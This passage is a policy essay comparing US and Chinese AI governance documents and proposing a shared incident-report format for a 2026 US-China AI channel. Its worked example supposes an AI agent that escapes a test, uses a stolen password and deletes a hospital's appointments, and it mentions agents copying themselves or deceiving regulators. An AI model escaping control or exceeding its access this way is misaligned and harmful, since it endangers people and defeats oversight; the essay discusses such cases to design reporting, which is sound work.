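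The researchers went through each document line by line and labelled every relevant passage with a risk, a governance approach or both. For example, a sentence asking outside testers to check whether a model can write malware could get one label for dangerous capabilities and another for external auditing. Most of the labels came from the AGORA archive. In total, they labelled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

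The researchers then graded how much the two countries' documents overlap on each topic. Overlap is strong if most or all of the passages show the same understanding, and moderate if there is some common understanding but also important differences. It is weak if most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and the public |
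| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing; new rules and institutions |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The documents overlap more on risks than on governance approaches. Siddiqui and colleagues grade the overlap as weak for only one of the eight risks, but for five of the 13 governance approaches. On transparency, for example, both countries want users to know more about the AI systems they use, but the documents overlap only weakly on requiring companies to disclose information. Siddiqui and colleagues don't explain their weak grades, so it is unclear where the disagreement lies.

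The strong grades rest partly on weak evidence. The American evidence on reliability is a definition from the standards institute NIST, "the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", which is a goal any government would share. The evidence on using AI to improve safety includes a paper from the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, which argues that wider access to models is a better defence than restricting them. That is different from using a model to find security flaws.

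The moderate grades are more useful because the researchers describe the differences. For example, American and Chinese documents both mention chemical weapons. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the question was how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, instead tested whether models produce forbidden content, and grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to write a recipe for nerve gas but answers fifty innocent-looking questions about laboratory equipment might pass the Chinese test and fail an American one.

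The American documents mostly call for adversarial testing of the most powerful models, while a Chinese standard applies to machine learning in general and covers both attackers who see only a model's answers and attackers who control its inner workings. The American documents favour auditing by outside testers because they are independent. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba recommends a "neutral third party organization" for companies that can't do the tests themselves.

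These grades reflect policies as of spring 2024, when the researchers collected the documents. About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that some American interests, such as influence over technical standards, have outlasted changes of president. But their American evidence on evaluating biological and cyber risks depends heavily on the revoked order.

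The collection also has more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents and three of the American ones. Two researchers graded each topic separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed, but they did not publish a formal measure of their initial agreement. The lack of this measure matters most at the border between moderate and weak, because both grades involve real differences and other readers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

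### Matching topics to talks

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different kinds of talks for different topics:

| Topic | Overlap | Who should discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for capabilities that threaten national security | Moderate | Governments |
| Keeping advanced models away from criminals and terrorists | Moderate, on preventing theft | Governments |
| Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing of commercial products | Strong on reliability, otherwise moderate | Standards bodies such as ISO |
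| Marking AI-generated content | Moderate | Industry groups |
| Compute thresholds and registration of models | Moderate | Legal scholars, unofficially |
| Using AI to make AI safer | Strong | Scientists, unofficially |

The researchers give governments the hardest topics, rather than simply those with the most agreement, because only governments can discuss secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. They would keep national security out of the standards talks, which makes progress there more likely but limits what the talks can achieve. If American and Chinese engineers agreed on how to measure a model's error rate, for example, a company could save money by running one test for both markets, but a biological attack would be no less likely.

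For marking AI-generated content, the researchers suggest the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to record where a picture or video came from. The coalition could admit Chinese companies without waiting for a treaty.

Unofficial talks let people test ideas their governments aren't ready to endorse. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, have agreed on "red lines" that include AI systems copying themselves and deceiving regulators. Diplomats can use such a list, but the scientists who signed it can't commit their governments to it.

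Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the topics with the most common ground aren't necessarily the most valuable to discuss. Two governments may learn more from discussing a test they run differently than from discussing a topic with more common ground, such as reliability.

### Why two studies disagree about privacy

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists privacy violations among the risks that the EU, the United States and China all name. It reports that all three consider unauthorised access to data, misuse and data breaches, and suggests that governments have room to cooperate. But privacy is the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap between the United States and China.

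AIR 2024 recorded whether a document names a risk, while Siddiqui and colleagues judged whether documents from the two countries reflect the same understanding of the risk and give it the same emphasis. This difference probably explains more of the conflict between the two studies than their choice of documents does, because both used Biden's order and several of the same Chinese rules.

The privacy section of Biden's order was largely about the government itself. It directed federal agencies to review the personal data they buy from commercial brokers and supported research into privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing the individuals in it. Siddiqui and colleagues found less about such technologies in the Chinese documents.

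China's Interim Measures bar companies that provide generative AI from collecting personal information they don't need or illegally passing on what users type, and require them to respond when people ask to correct or delete their data. But China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which AIR 2024 also covers, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. The EU's GDPR gives people rights against companies and most public bodies, and independent authorities enforce it.

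Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her depression. In China, the provider must protect what she wrote but may also have to know who she is. In the EU, her words count as health data, which has extra protection, and she can complain to an independent authority. In the US, Biden's order gave her no new right against the chatbot's provider. If all three governments signed a promise to "protect privacy in AI", each could keep its own rules, leaving her protections unchanged.

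The weak grade may still be too harsh, because Siddiqui and colleagues did not examine China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, which has much in common with the GDPR. Their picture of what Chinese companies must do is therefore incomplete. AIR 2024 warns that agreement on broad categories can be superficial, and that applies to its own list of shared risks. Negotiators would do better with a narrower topic, such as how to test whether a model reveals personal data from its training material.

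### What company documents add

Company documents can show what a short phrase in a law means in practice. A report by the Chinese company Tencent describes an automated platform that simulates many kinds of attack on its models, and measures to stop a model's parameters from leaking inside the organisation. American developers reported similar adversarial tests for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini. Companies in rival countries may therefore already use comparable methods, and their engineers could compare results before diplomats reach an agreement.

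Similar tests may measure different things. Developers in both countries test their models for bias, but the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. A bias test written for one country could miss problems in another, so a joint standard would have to specify a test's questions as well as its name.

Siddiqui and colleagues include company documents partly because large companies influence policy, for instance by helping to write technical standards. But this influence does not give them authority to make commitments for their governments. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' safety pledges, but the Chinese government did not sign the statement that other governments signed there.

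Talks between officials have also gone differently than the documents might suggest. In May 2024, while Siddiqui and colleagues were still analysing the documents they had collected, American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

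In November of that year, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Counting shared passages would not have predicted the failure in May or the agreement in November, because both outcomes depended on what each government thought it would lose.

### The forums of 2026

Talks between the US and Chinese governments revived in 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The next day, China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two announcements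 refer to the same technology, but use different terms because Trump prefers "super intelligence". The White House promised another meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models and warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Siddiqui and colleagues had also recommended talks on testing, but there is no evidence that their study influenced the agenda.

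After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this on 20 November, four days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. For example, they haven't said whether it would be enough for an officer to approve 200 targets in ten minutes because a program recommended them.

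The EU is aiming for a broader, global AI agreement. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, writes that the EU renewed its push in November and that European officials hope an agreement will be easier to reach now that Trump has lost Congress. Virkkunen is pursuing one for the Commission through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G7 is the easiest place to reach an agreement among similar legal systems, but China isn't a member.

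The American president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so Congress can't negotiate the agreement itself. It could pass a law with duties similar to the EU's, although Trump could veto it. Matching national laws might achieve more than a vague global promise, because each country's courts could enforce them.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called in September for a new global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release, Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports. On 3 December, Solomon said the body was urgently needed but did not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

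A proposed international board for AI is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability Board cannot enforce its recommendations and relies on its members, including the United States and China, to carry them out. This arrangement suits countries that agree about a danger but want to keep their own rules. It works in finance because national regulators can already inspect banks, but many countries have no agency that can inspect AI developers. Testing AI models before release would go well beyond the Financial Stability Board's role, since the AI board would need access to products that companies and governments regard as strategic secrets.

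On 22 September, Canada, Germany, South Africa and 17 other countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. Without the United States, such an institution could still set standards for its members but would have no right to inspect the American companies that develop many of the most capable models.

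The UN already has two bodies with more modest roles, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a Global Dialogue in which all member states can discuss AI governance. Neither can bind a government, but the dialogue gives a voice to countries without large AI developers. An escaped agent could attack hospitals and banks in those countries as easily as anywhere else.

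The International AI Safety Report is a better starting point for technical questions. Its experts summarise research without recommending policies, and the first edition had an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, including China. Governments could use it to agree on what a test can measure before they discuss who should have to run it.

### A common format for incident reports

The US-China incident channel is a good candidate for a practical agreement because both governments have already said they want it. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents the channel would cover, what each side would share or when it would open. A common report format could settle the first two questions.

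The EU and California already define "incident" differently, so the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on a meaning. The two governments would also need a single definition of the technology, so that nobody could later claim that an ordinary AI agent is not "super intelligence".

Experts disagree about what should trigger a report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company's agent copies files from a Chinese university and damages nothing. The United States would have to report this under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

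Triolo's trigger gives earlier warning, but it could produce so many reports that officials stop reading them. The governments could compromise by reporting an intrusion if the agent is still active or has reached a hospital, a power grid or a government network. The duty should cover only accidents, because no government will report its own espionage.

The form itself could be short. Imagine that an American developer's agent escapes from a test and deletes appointments from a hospital's booking system in Chengdu:

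| Question on the form | Answer in this case | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| When did it start, and when did the developer notice? | 3 March; 5 March | Shows how slowly the developer noticed |
| Which systems did it reach? | The hospital's booking system | The developer may not know them all |
| What did the agent do? | Used a stolen password and deleted appointments | Others could copy the method |
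| Did a person instruct it? | No, as far as the developer knows | The other government may not believe it |
| Is it still active? | Possibly | Admits a loss of control |
| What should the other side do now? | Change passwords and block four addresses | Few |

The form should leave out the model's parameters, its training methods and any security flaws that the hospital doesn't need to fix. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

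The hospital would get this warning only if the developer told its own government first. Triolo therefore argues that each country needs a domestic law requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosure, and the United States has no general federal reporting requirement of this kind. California's 15-day deadline would be far too late to save the appointments, and even the 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be slow.

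The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident offers a precedent for the agreement. Governments adopted it five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after Swedish monitors detected radiation. A country must report the time, place and type of an accident to any other country that the accident could affect. The United States and China have joined. Reports on accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary, and an AI agreement could make reports on military systems voluntary too.

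The comparison with radiation also shows that an AI agreement would be weak where foreign governments cannot verify a report. The hospital in Chengdu can check the American report against its own records of the intrusion, but if an agent escapes only within its developer's network, a foreign government has no such records. The format would therefore work best for incidents that cross a border.

The two governments could start without a treaty by each filling in the form for a past incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and comparing the results. Experts told VOA that even an initial exchange about recent incidents would show that both sides are serious. If the trial went well, the governments could agree on what triggers a report and when it is due, and make reporting binding later. Other countries could adopt the same form but keep their own deadlines, so a developer would not have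 to describe the same break-in differently for each country. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a reporting framework in 2025 that could serve as a draft. China is not a member, so it would probably want to negotiate the questions.

A communication channel also works only if someone is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests assigning dedicated technical staff, who could exchange routine messages even when their ministers aren't speaking. During the Cold War, the operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow tested it every hour.
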